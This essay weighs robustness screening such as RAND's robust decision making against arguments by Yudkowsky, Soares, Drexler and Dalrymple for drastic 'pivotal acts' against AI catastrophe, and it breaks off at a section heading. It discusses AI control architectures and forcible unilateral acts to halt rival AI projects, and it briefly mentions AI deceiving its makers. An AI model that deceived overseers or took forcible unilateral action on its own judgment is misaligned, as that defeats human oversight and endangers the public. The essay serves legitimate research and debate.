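# Robustness Screening and the Case for Decisive Action on AI Risk

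## What robustness screening and decisive action are, and how they collide

Robustness screening is a way of choosing between plans when nobody can reliably predict the future. An analyst tests each plan against many possible futures and keeps it only if it does tolerably well across them, no matter how well it does in the most likely one. The best-known form is robust decision making (RDM), which was developed at RAND, an American research institute, and uses simulation to find the conditions under which a plan fails. Some strategists who work on the dangers of advanced AI think the world will get safely through the arrival of very capable AI only if someone makes a bold move, such as stopping every dangerous AI project at once or putting new defences in place everywhere within months. They also accept that such a move could go badly in many futures, so if they are right, robustness screening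 might reject the plan the world needs.

Suppose a government asks a powerful AI planning system how to prevent an AI catastrophe. The system proposes a drastic plan to install a monitoring device in every large data centre on earth within three months and let the devices shut down any attempt to train a dangerous AI. The alternative is a gradual plan of technical standards, inspections and treaties. Nobody knows whether AI is easy to align (to make it do what people intend) or whether this is a *hard world*, in which alignment is difficult and ordinary, gradual measures do not prevent catastrophe. Nobody knows, either, whether the devices would work or whether they contain a flaw that would let whoever finds it first control the world's computing. The scores below, out of 100, are made up for illustration.

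| Future | Drastic plan | Gradual plan | Regret of drastic plan | Regret of gradual plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment easy, devices work | 60 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Alignment easy, devices flawed | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Hard world, devices work | 95 | 5 | 0 | 90 |
| Hard world, devices flawed | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which people can list the possible futures but have no agreed way to say how likely each one is. Two well-informed researchers may both accept these four rows, even though one thinks a hard world is almost certain and the other thinks it very unlikely. The *ensemble* is the set of futures the analyst tests the plans against, which has four rows here and far more in serious work. *Regret* is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan, so in the first row the drastic plan has a regret of 90 minus 60, or 30. A *satisficing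 threshold* is the level of performance that counts as good enough, say 50.

A *veto* is the screen's rejection of a plan, however well the plan does in some futures. If a plan must score at least 50 in every row, the drastic plan fails because it scores 0 in two rows, despite its 95 in the third row. The gradual plan also fails, because it scores 5 in both hard worlds. The largest regret is 90 for each plan, so it doesn't separate them either. Choosing between them requires a bet either that the devices will work, which favors the drastic plan, or that alignment is easy, which favors the gradual one.

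### The open agency architecture

The planning system in this case resembles one that has actually been proposed. Drexler, writing at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that people should organise powerful AI the way they already organise large projects. His "open agency" model divides planning and action between people and separate AI systems, whereas much of the older thinking about AI risk was about a single agent that makes plans for its own goals, possibly in secret, and then acts on them. In Drexler's model, people supply a goal as a prompt, and several generative models (the type of system behind chatbots) draft competing plans, most of which are never used. Other models criticise and compare the drafts. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, on a schedule and within a budget, while independent monitoring shows people where the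 plan needs revision.

The work is divided by role, and a system of any ability may fill any role. Safety therefore depends on independent critics catching a bad plan and on each step being small enough for people to correct, not on keeping the planner weak. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler has people choose between plans, with AI systems advising them on problems and trade-offs.

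A robustness screen would fit after plans are drafted and before people choose among them. Drexler's model doesn't specify what standard the critics should apply, and performance across an ensemble of futures is one candidate. The people choosing would then see which plans had passed and in which futures the others had failed. It would still have to be decided whether failing the screen rules a plan out or only informs their choice, which matters a great deal if every plan has failed.

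David Dalrymple, who writes under the name davidad, took over the name and many of the ideas and built a much more formal version. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, set it out in four steps:

1. Near-human-level AI systems help experts to write a mathematical model of the world, and help the people affected to state formally what must not happen.
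2. A training process searches for a strategy inside that model, and software tries to prove that the strategy respects the stated limits.
3. People examine the result with other methods, such as attempts to provoke it into misbehaving.
4. The strategy goes into use through narrow agents with time limits, perhaps a week for the high-level system and a minute for an agent under it, so that people can stop and start again.

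This version centres on something very close to a robustness screen. Because scientific theories compete, the "model of the world" is a collection of models, and a strategy is tested against the one in which it does worst. Kolly and Segerie compare the problem with share prices, where an analyst may have a good formula for ordinary movements and still have to allow for a crash to which no one can assign a probability. The method therefore doesn't need a probability for every theory. It helps only with dangers that somebody has thought to include, as they acknowledge, so a future missing from the collection cannot lead to a veto.

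Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at ARIA, a British funding agency, turns the test into a rule for letting an AI system into use. In slightly simplified notation, people may deploy the system only if

for every C in I: E[unsafe | C] ≤ p%

Here I is the family of plausible starting conditions, C is one of them, and the left-hand side is the chance that events take an unsafe course from C. The rule tolerates a small risk under each starting condition, but because it must hold for every one, a good result under one condition cannot make up for a bad result under another. Dalrymple contrasts this with the usual practice of asking an AI model a finite set of questions and measuring how often its answers are unsafe, which gives little assurance about questions outside the set.

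The definition of "unsafe" matters as much as the limit. One of Dalrymple's example specifications sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have escaped harm if the AI had done nothing. He has in mind controllers for systems such as power grids, but the wording has an odd consequence when applied to the drastic plan. If alignment is hard and inaction would harm everybody, nothing the plan does can count as harm, whereas if alignment is easy, even one additional casualty counts. A screen built on this pattern would be lenient towards drastic action where inaction is fatal, but would veto it because of the futures in which the world would have been fine anyway.

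In Dalrymple's design, the mathematical check is followed by a human one. Diverse groups of stakeholders decide which risks are acceptable and whether each deployment goes ahead, aiming for benefits to exceed risks "in expectation". This standard differs from the mathematical one. An expectation is an average weighted by probability, and under deep uncertainty there are no agreed probabilities to use as weights.

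The design is cautious, but its purpose is to change the world's situation drastically. In his note *Threat Model*, Dalrymple says the core question is how to build an AI system that helps to "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. The acute risk period is the time during which the spread of advanced AI leaves the world exposed to an irrecoverable disaster. Kolly and Segerie report that most of the formal requirements on the strategy are prohibitions, but that some describe the world-changing task of ending this period. Their examples of how a system might do it are "nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot". They call the task a "pivotal process", a term that other writers keep for a change that many institutions bring about together. A strategy must therefore pass a cautious gate and also achieve a decisive result, so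 it can fail by being too dangerous or by achieving too little.

Decisive action can be gradual and cooperative. The 2024 thesis says that developers should use safe designs to end the acute risk period "as soon as possible", yet its worked example allows ten years and relies on agreement. In that example, two rival developers each choose between safe and mainstream methods. If both choose safe methods, each gets a payoff of 0.66; if both choose mainstream methods, each gets 0.28. If only one chooses safe methods, that developer gets 0.08 and the rival gets 0.51. Neither developer therefore gains by abandoning safe methods when both use them, or by being the only one to adopt them. The payoffs are based on an assumed 50 per cent chance of an accident with mainstream methods, which Dalrymple chose as the value expressing the least confidence, not as a forecast.

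The programme has since dropped its plan to bring all powerful AI under one gatekeeper, though it has kept the tools for checking. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, which made a dedicated team for the machine-learning part seem much less valuable. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), a second version of the thesis, Ammann judges timely international consensus on the gatekeeper less likely and focuses instead on society's resilience, with cybersecurity as the first application.

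### What a pivotal act is

The usual name for a decisive step of this kind is "pivotal act". *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, which objects to loose use of the term, traces it to a 2015 entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. Yudkowsky defined pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He called it a guarded term because he expected people to stretch it until their own work qualified. For example, a paper on driverless cars and unemployment might, through a long chain of effects, make nations slightly friendlier and an AI arms race slightly less likely. The original entry excludes such a paper because it is one contribution among many.

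One of the entry's examples of a qualifying act involves no force. An AI of limited scope builds a device that scans human brains, and fifty researchers then run as simulations at 10,000 times normal speed. They would still have to solve the alignment problem, and might fail, but they would have decades or centuries to try while very little time passed in the outside world. The definition also covers an act in which one group uses advanced AI to stop all other AI projects, whether they consent or not. This *forcible unilateral act* is the contested kind, and many people now think of it when they hear the term.

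"Pivotal" at first applied to any event with enormous long-run consequences, including catastrophes. Researchers found that this left them without a precise term for the good events, so by late 2021 they were using "pivotal act" only for good events that overturn the existing situation, either by securing a win or by making one drastically more likely. The complaint about loose usage is that people later began applying the term to anything that delays advanced AI by some years. According to one reply, a delay can qualify if somebody has a second plan for using the extra years to achieve lasting safety.

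Another commenter would drop the term because it encourages people to look for heroic interventions, when the safety of a complex system, such as a nuclear power plant, comes mostly from many layers of protection. Its defenders answer that advanced AI destroys the world by default and that only deliberate, major action will prevent this.

### A large effect and a variable result

The definition concerns the size of the effect and includes nothing about force, secrecy or risk. A robustness screen, by contrast, examines how results differ from one future to another. The original entry compares developing AI to dealing from a pack of cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good outcome and a black ace a disaster. Raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent would be welcome but not pivotal.

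Two hypothetical acts, both pivotal by the definition, are tested on an ensemble of ten futures. The first gives a 90 per cent chance of a good outcome in every future. The second guarantees a good outcome in nine futures and a disaster in the tenth. Averaged equally across the ten futures, both acts have the same chance of a good outcome. A screen that requires at least a 50 per cent chance in every future accepts the first act and rejects the second. Under a screen based on regret, the result for the second act depends on how other plans do in the tenth future. If they all end in disaster there, the second act has no regret in that future.

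The definition alone, then, does not mean that a decisive plan will be vetoed. A plan risks a veto when its success depends on something unknown, such as the flaw in the monitoring devices. A modest plan can have the same weakness, as the gradual one does in a hard world. The later usage reserves the term "pivotal act" for acts that turn out well, so beforehand an analyst can judge only a plan for one, which may fail.

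Whether a screen would in practice veto the plans that these strategists think necessary depends on four disputed points:

- People disagree about the rule: a screen may demand an acceptable result in every future, compare regrets, or settle for success in most futures.
- They disagree about which futures belong in the ensemble, and about how likely the hard worlds among them are.
- They disagree about whether a veto leaves the world roughly as safe as it was, or whether the danger grows while everyone waits for a better plan.
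- They disagree about whether anyone can check a drastic plan well enough in advance to know in which futures it would fail.

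## The case for screening plans by robustness

Planners usually gather the evidence, settle on the most likely future and choose the plan that does best in it. This works well when the forecast is good. Advocates of robustness screening object that the chosen plan may be catastrophic under other assumptions. If the evidence doesn't exclude those assumptions, the planners have taken a large risk without examining it.

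Britain was right to expect a pandemic, but its response to Covid-19 failed because of an assumption about how the illness would spread. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic headed the government's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The preparations made no allowance for a disease that people could pass on without having symptoms, as they could with Covid-19.

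A single assumption can also reverse the answer to a policy question. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed a law that has the federal government cover insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks if the insurers offer cover against attacks of every size. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, members of Congress wanted to know whether it would cost taxpayers money or save them money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost money. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that both had assumed a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND's researchers instead varied that payment from nothing to the full loss, along with 16 other unknowns, and ran thousands of combinations. The law saved taxpayers money over a very wide range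 of them, and the two agencies would have reached the opposite answer if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation.

An analyst can fall into the same trap with the drastic plan to put a monitoring device in every large data centre. Suppose the analyst uses the same made-up scores, puts the chance of a hard world and the chance that the devices work at 80 per cent each, and treats the two as independent. The drastic plan then averages about 70 and the gradual plan 22, so the analyst recommends the drastic one. But that plan scores 0 if the devices are flawed, which has a one-in-five chance on the analyst's own figures. These probabilities are also guesses, and a colleague who puts the chance of a hard world at 20 per cent and the chance of working devices at 50 per cent gets about 34 for the drastic plan and 73 for the gradual one.

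Screening also lets people who expect different futures analyze a plan together. Lempert and colleagues argue that when planners begin with a prediction, people either fight over it and decide nothing, or believe it and become overconfident. RDM runs the analysis "backward", so analysts begin with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail.

### How robust decision making works

RDM grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of war. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics at RAND challenged advocates of the simulations to predict the fighting. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the advocates had two months to do the work. They declined, saying their models were meant to give insight, not predictions. RDM's developers later decided that the sceptics had set the wrong test. A model that cannot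 predict a war may still help a navy decide which ships to send, if analysts run it under many assumptions and see which ones lead to trouble for the fleet. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) restates the aim as making better decisions rather than better predictions.

An early study by Robalino and Lempert (2000) goes through the whole procedure. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020), a philosophical examination of the method, uses it as its example. Robalino and Lempert wanted to know whether a government that taxes carbon emissions should also subsidise low-carbon technology. Economists broadly accept the case for a carbon price, but technology subsidies have a mixed record, and people's opinions of them often follow their opinions of government.

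Analysts start with a model that connects actions to results. Robalino and Lempert simulated an economy of many producers who periodically choose between energy technologies with high, medium or low emissions. The producers have different preferences and don't know exactly how well a new technology works, so they learn by trying it or asking others who have. The technology's cost may also fall as more producers adopt it. A good technology can therefore stall because producers wait for others to adopt it first.

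The candidate plans come next. Here they were a carbon tax, a technology subsidy, and both together, with doing nothing as a comparison. The tax rose each year but fell back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended once the technology had either caught on or clearly failed.

The third step is to set ranges for the unknowns. Some numbers in the model were known well enough to enter as a single value, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, about 280 parts per million. Thirty others were deeply uncertain. For example, the research supported only a range from 0 to 0.1 for how strongly economic growth responds to the cost of energy. Robalino and Lempert also required the model to reproduce the previous fifty years of economic growth and the market shares of energy technologies, and they allowed no technology to spread faster than the fastest on record.

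Thirty unknowns still allow far more combinations than anyone can examine, so Robalino and Lempert used a search program to find a set of futures that was as varied as possible. All 1,611 futures in the set match the record from 1950 to 2000, yet their emissions for the middle of this century differ by up to a factor of ten. A planner could use the same fifty years of data to defend any of them as a best guess.

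Next, the analysts run each plan in each future and calculate its regret. Robalino and Lempert measured regret in world economic output. The tax alone and the combined policy consistently did better than the subsidy alone or doing nothing, which left two serious candidates.

The analysts then search for the conditions under which each plan does badly. Robalino and Lempert picked out the five unknowns most closely linked to future emissions. One was the damage from climate change. The other four concerned the spread of technology: how fast costs fall with wider use, how fast producers learn from one another, how much they dislike risk, and how they weigh price against performance. The combined policy had lower and steadier regret than the tax alone, except where technologies spread easily or climate damage was low. Even where the tax alone was better, adding the subsidy caused little regret,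 while leaving it out in the other futures caused a good deal more. They concluded that the combination was probably the more robust choice.

In the last step, if the search has exposed a weakness, the participants change the plan or add a new one, and run the test again. Robalino and Lempert also tested their own conclusion by having a program search the unknowns they had so far left out for a plausible future that would contradict it. The program ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

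The conclusion depends on the model, which gives a large role to the ways new technologies fail to spread. Standard economic models represent these failures poorly. An economist who thinks they are rare will not be persuaded by the number of futures considered, but can at least see which four unknowns to argue about.

### Trade-offs, and where a veto comes in

Lempert and others wrote in 2006 that "RDM does not determine the best strategy", in a passage that Mogensen and Thorstad quote. The simulations are meant to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to weigh. RDM's developers recommend plans with small regret over a wide range of futures, but as far as Mogensen and Thorstad could find, they give no rule for how small the regret must be, and presumably leave that to the people making the decision.

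Such a trade-off is easy to draw for the monitoring devices. If h is the chance of a hard world and w the chance that the devices work, and the two are independent, the average scores are

drastic plan: w × (60 + 35h)

gradual plan: 90 − 85h

The drastic plan does better only when

w > (90 − 85h) / (60 + 35h)

If the chance of a hard world (h) is 50 per cent, the devices' chance of working (w) must be at least 61 per cent for the drastic plan to be the better choice. If h is 80 per cent, w need only be 25 per cent. If h is below 25 per cent, the drastic plan is the worse choice even if the devices are certain to work. Robalino and Lempert drew a similar break-even line for their two policies, with the chance of serious climate damage on one axis and the chance that technologies spread badly on the other. Decision-makers can use such a line even if they disagree on the exact values of h and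 w, as long as their estimates fall on the same side of it.

A hard veto is therefore an addition to RDM. Anyone who adds one must decide what counts as failure, in how many futures a plan may fail, and whether a plan that fails too often is rejected or repaired. RDM's developers routinely repair plans.

A case from southern California shows that ordinary practice is far from a veto. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a regional water supplier, planned to meet growing demand by using 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, without considering climate change. RAND's researchers tested the plan in 200 simulated futures, and the agency counted it as failing in any future where the total cost was at least 20 per cent above the best estimate. According to Lempert and colleagues, it failed in about 120 of them. The failures came from a combination of three conditions: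 at least 10 per cent less rain and snow, a drop of at least 3 per cent in the amount that seeps into the ground, and larger climate effects than expected on imported water.

The agency kept the plan but added regular reviews, with corrections if a shortage was building up, and some early investment in recycling and in storing water from wet years. The revised plan failed in 25 of the 200 futures. A bigger package would have removed nearly all the failures, but it was harder to carry out, and the agency settled for the revised plan. That plan would have failed a screen that required success in every future.

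The agency could accept 25 failures because a failure meant a larger bill. A flaw in devices that control the world's computing might put one group permanently in charge of everyone. Good results in other scenarios cannot make up for a permanent failure, and nobody can revise the plan afterwards. This is the best reason for going beyond RDM and giving the screen a veto. Dalrymple's requirement that an AI system meet its safety limit under every plausible starting condition follows the same reasoning. But the argument applies equally to a modest plan if its failure in a hard world would be just as permanent.

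### Why some people want this for AI

RAND's researchers have mostly used RDM on problems such as water, energy and coastal protection. The reason to extend it to AI is that AI seems to fit the description of deep uncertainty unusually well. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines the term more broadly than the usual definition about probabilities, as a situation in which experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. Disputes about advanced AI involve all three.

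Forecasters agree little about how likely different AI futures are. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review predictions of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction. In one large survey of experts, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. People with similar training in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of asking when such AI will arrive. They count robustness to shocks among the qualities of a good strategy, but think flexibility and quick adaptation matter more when time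 is short. They also warn that if the earliest forecasts are right, events may overtake much of the preparation.

Lempert (2025) makes the most general case for screening plans by robustness in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, a paper for RAND. The Great Acceleration is the unprecedented growth of human activity and its effects on the planet over about 75 years. Lempert thinks it has made some transformation of society inevitable, and that experts, like decision-makers, will face surprises. In such a period, experts who offer predictions can damage trust and hinder good decisions. He wants them to use several models at once, keep learning, and develop robust solutions with the people who must live with them.

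Later that year, Lempert's essay on climate policy, *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), counted disruptive new technologies among the results of this growth. It called on experts to help identify policies that will turn out well whatever the future brings. Hardly any plan for AI could literally meet that standard.

Writers on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, have proposed applying the method to AI. *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* claims that deep uncertainty makes expected-utility reasoning, which weights each outcome by its probability, "virtually useless", and recommends the method instead for risks to humanity's existence. That claim goes too far, because Robalino and Lempert did use probabilities to draw their chart, though they didn't rely on a single set of them.

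A companion article suggests simulating governments, companies, campaign groups and users as separate agents with their own aims. An analyst could run the model with superintelligent AI arriving quickly and without safeguards, then with strict international rules, and with many thousands of combinations in between. The article presents this as a first sketch. The difficult part, deciding how the agents would behave, remains to be done.

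Another forum post proposes a free software model that research institutes could adapt to test their own policies. To show why a handful of scenarios isn't enough, its author works through a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. China might blockade the island or invade it. The chip factories might survive, fall into Chinese hands or be blown up by their owners. The United States might or might not have stockpiled chips, and the Dutch government might or might not restrict exports of the machines that make them. Each of these outcomes changes what an institute should recommend, and there are soon too many combinations to plan for one by one. The author knew of nobody modelling AI governance this way. The author also warns that if every institute tests its plans on versions of the same model, they will all overlook the same things.

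### What analysts have tested so far

The closest thing to a robustness screen for AI crises is a pilot that Mengesha and colleagues ran in the summer of 2026. They wanted to know which capabilities a government should have ready, such as the ability to contain an AI system already in use. They wrote scenarios for four dangers: loss of control over AI, concentration of power through AI, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. For each danger, they chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intends the harm, and tried to cover all eight combinations of answers. They aimed for variety, without considering how likely each scenario was.

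Members of the team judged, without running simulations, whether each capability would be useful in each scenario, whether a government could deploy it without preparation, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help, and how much harm it would do to others. The full exercise would cover 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios. The team rated only 13 capabilities, none more than twice, and says it considers the resulting rankings tentative.

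Mengesha and colleagues compared several rules for setting priorities. Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked near the top under most of them, including the "no-regret" rule, which counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing serious harm. The exception was a "decisive-only" rule, which counts a scenario only if the capability would change the course of the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share of all. Strategists who favour decisive action therefore have reason to worry that a screen rewarding breadth can rank coordination, which helps a little in almost every scenario, above a measure that is seldom needed but would stop the crisis.

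The pilot also casts doubt on the idea that modest, widely useful measures together provide safety. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were necessary, so a government that lacked any one of them might be no better off than one with none. The pilot had so few raters that this is more a hypothesis than a finding.

All of this concerns what a government should be able to do once a crisis has begun, not whether to carry out a drastic plan beforehand. No published analysis appears to have tested a pivotal act with RDM or a comparable method. Lempert, RDM's best-known developer, has worked on AI governance, but with another method. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop in June 2024 at which 12 participants imagined a flourishing world in 2045 and worked backwards to the steps that might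 have led there. The organisers deliberately left existential risk aside.

Robalino and Lempert could reject any simulated future that failed to reproduce fifty years of economic history. An analyst testing a pivotal act would have no such record of the arrival of AI systems more capable than people, and so would have far less evidence for rejecting futures. The result would depend heavily on which futures the analyst had thought to include.

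### The missing track record

There is little evidence that decisions made with RDM turn out better than others, and this is a serious gap in the screeners' case. Mogensen and Thorstad wrote in 2020 that the methods were "too young to have a suitable track record". RDM's developers had acknowledged in 2006 that the claim that it improves decisions needed empirical testing. Researchers have since evaluated some of its charts, tools and working methods in laboratories and with practising planners, but the developers say much more of this work is needed.

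RAND can show that its work has had influence. Congress renewed the terrorism insurance law, and Lempert and colleagues say that the analysis contributed significantly to the debate. The Californian agency won support for its plan even from ratepayers who were dubious about climate change, and other water agencies have adopted the method. These are real achievements, but RAND is reporting on its own work, and a bad plan can still win wide support.

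Better evidence would be hard to get, because only one future happens. If rainfall in southern California holds steady, the agency's extra measures will look wasteful, and if it drops sharply, they will look wise, but neither outcome would show much about how good the method is. An evaluator would have to follow many decisions, some made with RDM and some without, until their results were known. That may be possible for water agencies, but it isn't for plans to prevent an AI catastrophe, because the world will go through the transition to advanced AI only once.

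Best-guess planning has no record of success with advanced AI either, so the gap is no reason to go back to it. The gap weakens the case for a veto more than the case for RDM as its developers describe it. If an analyst lays out the trade-offs using a poor model, the people in charge can still overrule the analysis, but a binding veto based on the same model could eliminate the only plan that would have worked.

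## The case that only a decisive act will be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the term "pivotal act", expects every modest plan to fail. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, and gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The early items on his list amount to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

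1. An unaligned AI above a certain level of ability would kill everyone, and nobody would get a second try.
2. A developer who builds a safe AI does not thereby stop other developers from building an unsafe one.
3. Gradual measures, whether technical or political, will not stop the others in time.
4. So if humanity is to survive, somebody must do something large enough to end the danger.

Yudkowsky has asked people who summarise him not to single out one point as his main one, because what he stresses depends on what the other person doubts. But this argument depends most on the claim that gradual measures will not be enough. Someone who believes that unaligned AI would kill everyone, and that a careful developer cannot restrain a careless one, can still expect safety research, inspections and treaties to catch up, and would then see no need for a decisive act.

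### Why gradual measures might fail

Engineers usually learn by building things that break. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment that way too, if they had a hundred years and could start again after every disaster. He supposes that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would let researchers build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, in about six months. But researchers can't try again after an AI kills everyone. He also expects weaker systems to give only partial warning, because some of the worst problems, such as an AI deliberately deceiving its makers, would appear only at high levels of ability.

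Many critics do not accept the argument beyond this point. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, finds the central thesis of Yudkowsky's later book on the subject unproven. In a written debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AI looked very difficult. But he was unsure whether anyone would have to face that version of the problem, and thought some of the most important evidence from the previous decade pointed towards an easier one.

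Yudkowsky's deck of cards also explains why he thinks one safe project is not enough. An AI that plays chess or trades shares is an ordinary card, and dealing it doesn't remove the aces, which are superintelligences, from the deck. Dealing one per cent more slowly doesn't help much either. In *AGI Ruin* he guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. In the 2021 debate, his best case was that the period in which only a few have AGI would last three months to two years.

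One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum rejects this step. The commenter expects governments and large companies to stay far enough ahead of everyone else that, if someone built a dangerous AI, they could contain it by cutting off its resources and exposing its plans.

Yudkowsky argues against gradual measures most fully in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argues that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close his laboratory, Google would replace him, and that if a government ruined one AI company, other companies would buy the chips it would have bought. Preventing the construction of one coal-fired power station leaves the world a little cooler, so partial success is worthwhile. He thinks AI is different because shutting down 5 per cent of AI research today would only slightly delay everyone's death.

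The argument works well against measures that take one participant out of the race. It is weaker against measures that bind all participants, such as conditions on the sale of every advanced chip, which can start modestly and tighten over time. Whether they could tighten fast enough depends on how much time there is, and Yudkowsky's estimate of three months to two years rests on his own picture of how AI will develop. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander describes a camp of incrementalists who favour a moderate, cautious approach that keeps them on good terms with industry, universities and governments. They have to believe there is time for it to work.

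### Safe but useless

Yudkowsky's example of a perfectly safe AI is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The rock would not take over the world, but it also would not stop anyone from building an AI that does. He notes that people can always think of a way such an object might help, such as using it to smash a hostile machine. *AGI Ruin* uses a sponge instead. Somebody can build the sponge and declare victory, but a rival laboratory still destroys the world six months later.

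A more realistic case is an AI confined so tightly that it can only search for proofs of theorems its makers chose in advance. Software checks each proof and discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. Such a system might be safe, but nobody at MIRI could see how to save the world with it. In 2021, Ngo asked about a similar AI that would make great progress in mathematics without any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that if there were a way to save the world just by proving theorems, it would immediately become the obvious line of research. He objected only that such safe systems couldn't do anything decisive.

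He does count running the fifty simulated researchers as decisive. At 10,000 times normal speed, they would have 2,500 years to work on alignment while three months passed outside. A common reply is that anyone who could run human minds on a computer could already build an AI more capable than people, so the researchers would arrive too late.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning things an AI could do while still too weak to be dangerous that would prevent every other AI from destroying the world. If people could do such a thing themselves, he reasons, they could do it now. If they can't, the AI must be able to work out things that they cannot, and an AI with that ability is dangerous. He adds that people have looked for a weak act and found none.

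The search is some evidence that no weak act exists, but it isn't proof. The reasoning also fails to distinguish between two explanations for why nobody has acted. People may be unable to stop dangerous AI, or they may be able but unwilling. If they are only unwilling, an act that uses no advanced AI is possible, and Yudkowsky's later proposals depend on such an act being possible.

### Why holders of this view distrust screens

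Yudkowsky would accept an AI that carries out a pivotal task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, uses the same figure to define a "safe" AGI. Neither considers these good odds, but both think that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from almost certain extinction to an even chance, and that a developer who had got that far could reduce the risk much further with a little more effort. Yudkowsky puts the risk after that extra work at under 5 per cent.

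Even 5 per cent is 500 times the 1-in-10,000 limit on harm in Dalrymple's example specification. The kind of chance also matters, and a reader asked Soares whether the 50 per cent was his own estimate or that of somebody who knew as much as is practical about the AI's consequences. If the chance reflects ignorance about whether the design works, an analyst would put two futures in the ensemble, one in which the design works and one in which it kills a billion people. A screen that requires an acceptable result in every future would then reject the plan, however small the developers thought the chance of disaster.

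Soares thinks this kind of caution is a mistake. He points out that people in ordinary engineering don't treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else, and he rejects any principle that forbids risks even when the benefits clearly outweigh them. He calls a safe but useless AI an easy substitute for the harder goal of an AI that can safely end the acute risk period.

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky told Ngo that no sufficiently powerful act lay inside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without seeming extreme. If funders and researchers reject whatever sounds alarming, they will reject every plan he thinks strong enough and be left with plans that nobody minds but that change nothing, such as a paper on self-driving cars and unemployment that its author already knows how to finish.

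That is a fair criticism of some screens. Dalrymple's rule limits the chance of an unsafe outcome under every plausible starting condition. The painted rock always passes if "unsafe" means only harm that the AI itself causes, but it fails in every hard world if "unsafe" means any catastrophe, including one caused by somebody else's AI. RDM's analysts compare what happens to the world under each plan, so they would find the rock exactly as bad as doing nothing and reject both, provided someone had included a hard world in the ensemble.

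The more practical danger is that when every plan fails the screen, people carry on as before, which may be the worst plan of all. An analyst can guard against this by testing inaction alongside the other plans, as Robalino and Lempert did with their carbon policies, and by reporting its regret to decision-makers. Pivotal-act strategists would then have much less reason to distrust the screen, though they would still dispute the futures in it.

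### Who may act

Soares would like a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration to steer the arrival of AGI. None exists, so he thinks the task falls to whoever can prevent the catastrophe. He doesn't expect a committee to do it well, judging by how committee-run institutions perform now.

He also accepts that it would be wrong for a small group to decide how the future goes. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to make their moral code permanent. He therefore thinks the group should end the immediate danger, make no other lasting decisions, and hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. With nobody about to destroy the world, people could take as long as they needed to design that process.

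Soares is fairly confident that the group would hand over power. He argues that anyone able to solve alignment would have to be unusually competent and clear-headed, and that such people would tend to see why they shouldn't impose their own values. As far as he knows, all the serious alignment researchers already want to avoid doing so. This is thin support for a plan with such high stakes, because it rests on the intentions of a small circle of researchers, and the first people to control such an AI might instead be a company's owners or an army. An analyst would have to include futures in which those people kept the power, and these would count heavily against the plan in a screen that gives special weight to permanent failures. The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects that even intending to carry out a forcible act would frighten rivals and governments long before anyone could do it.

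### How hard the AI would be to align

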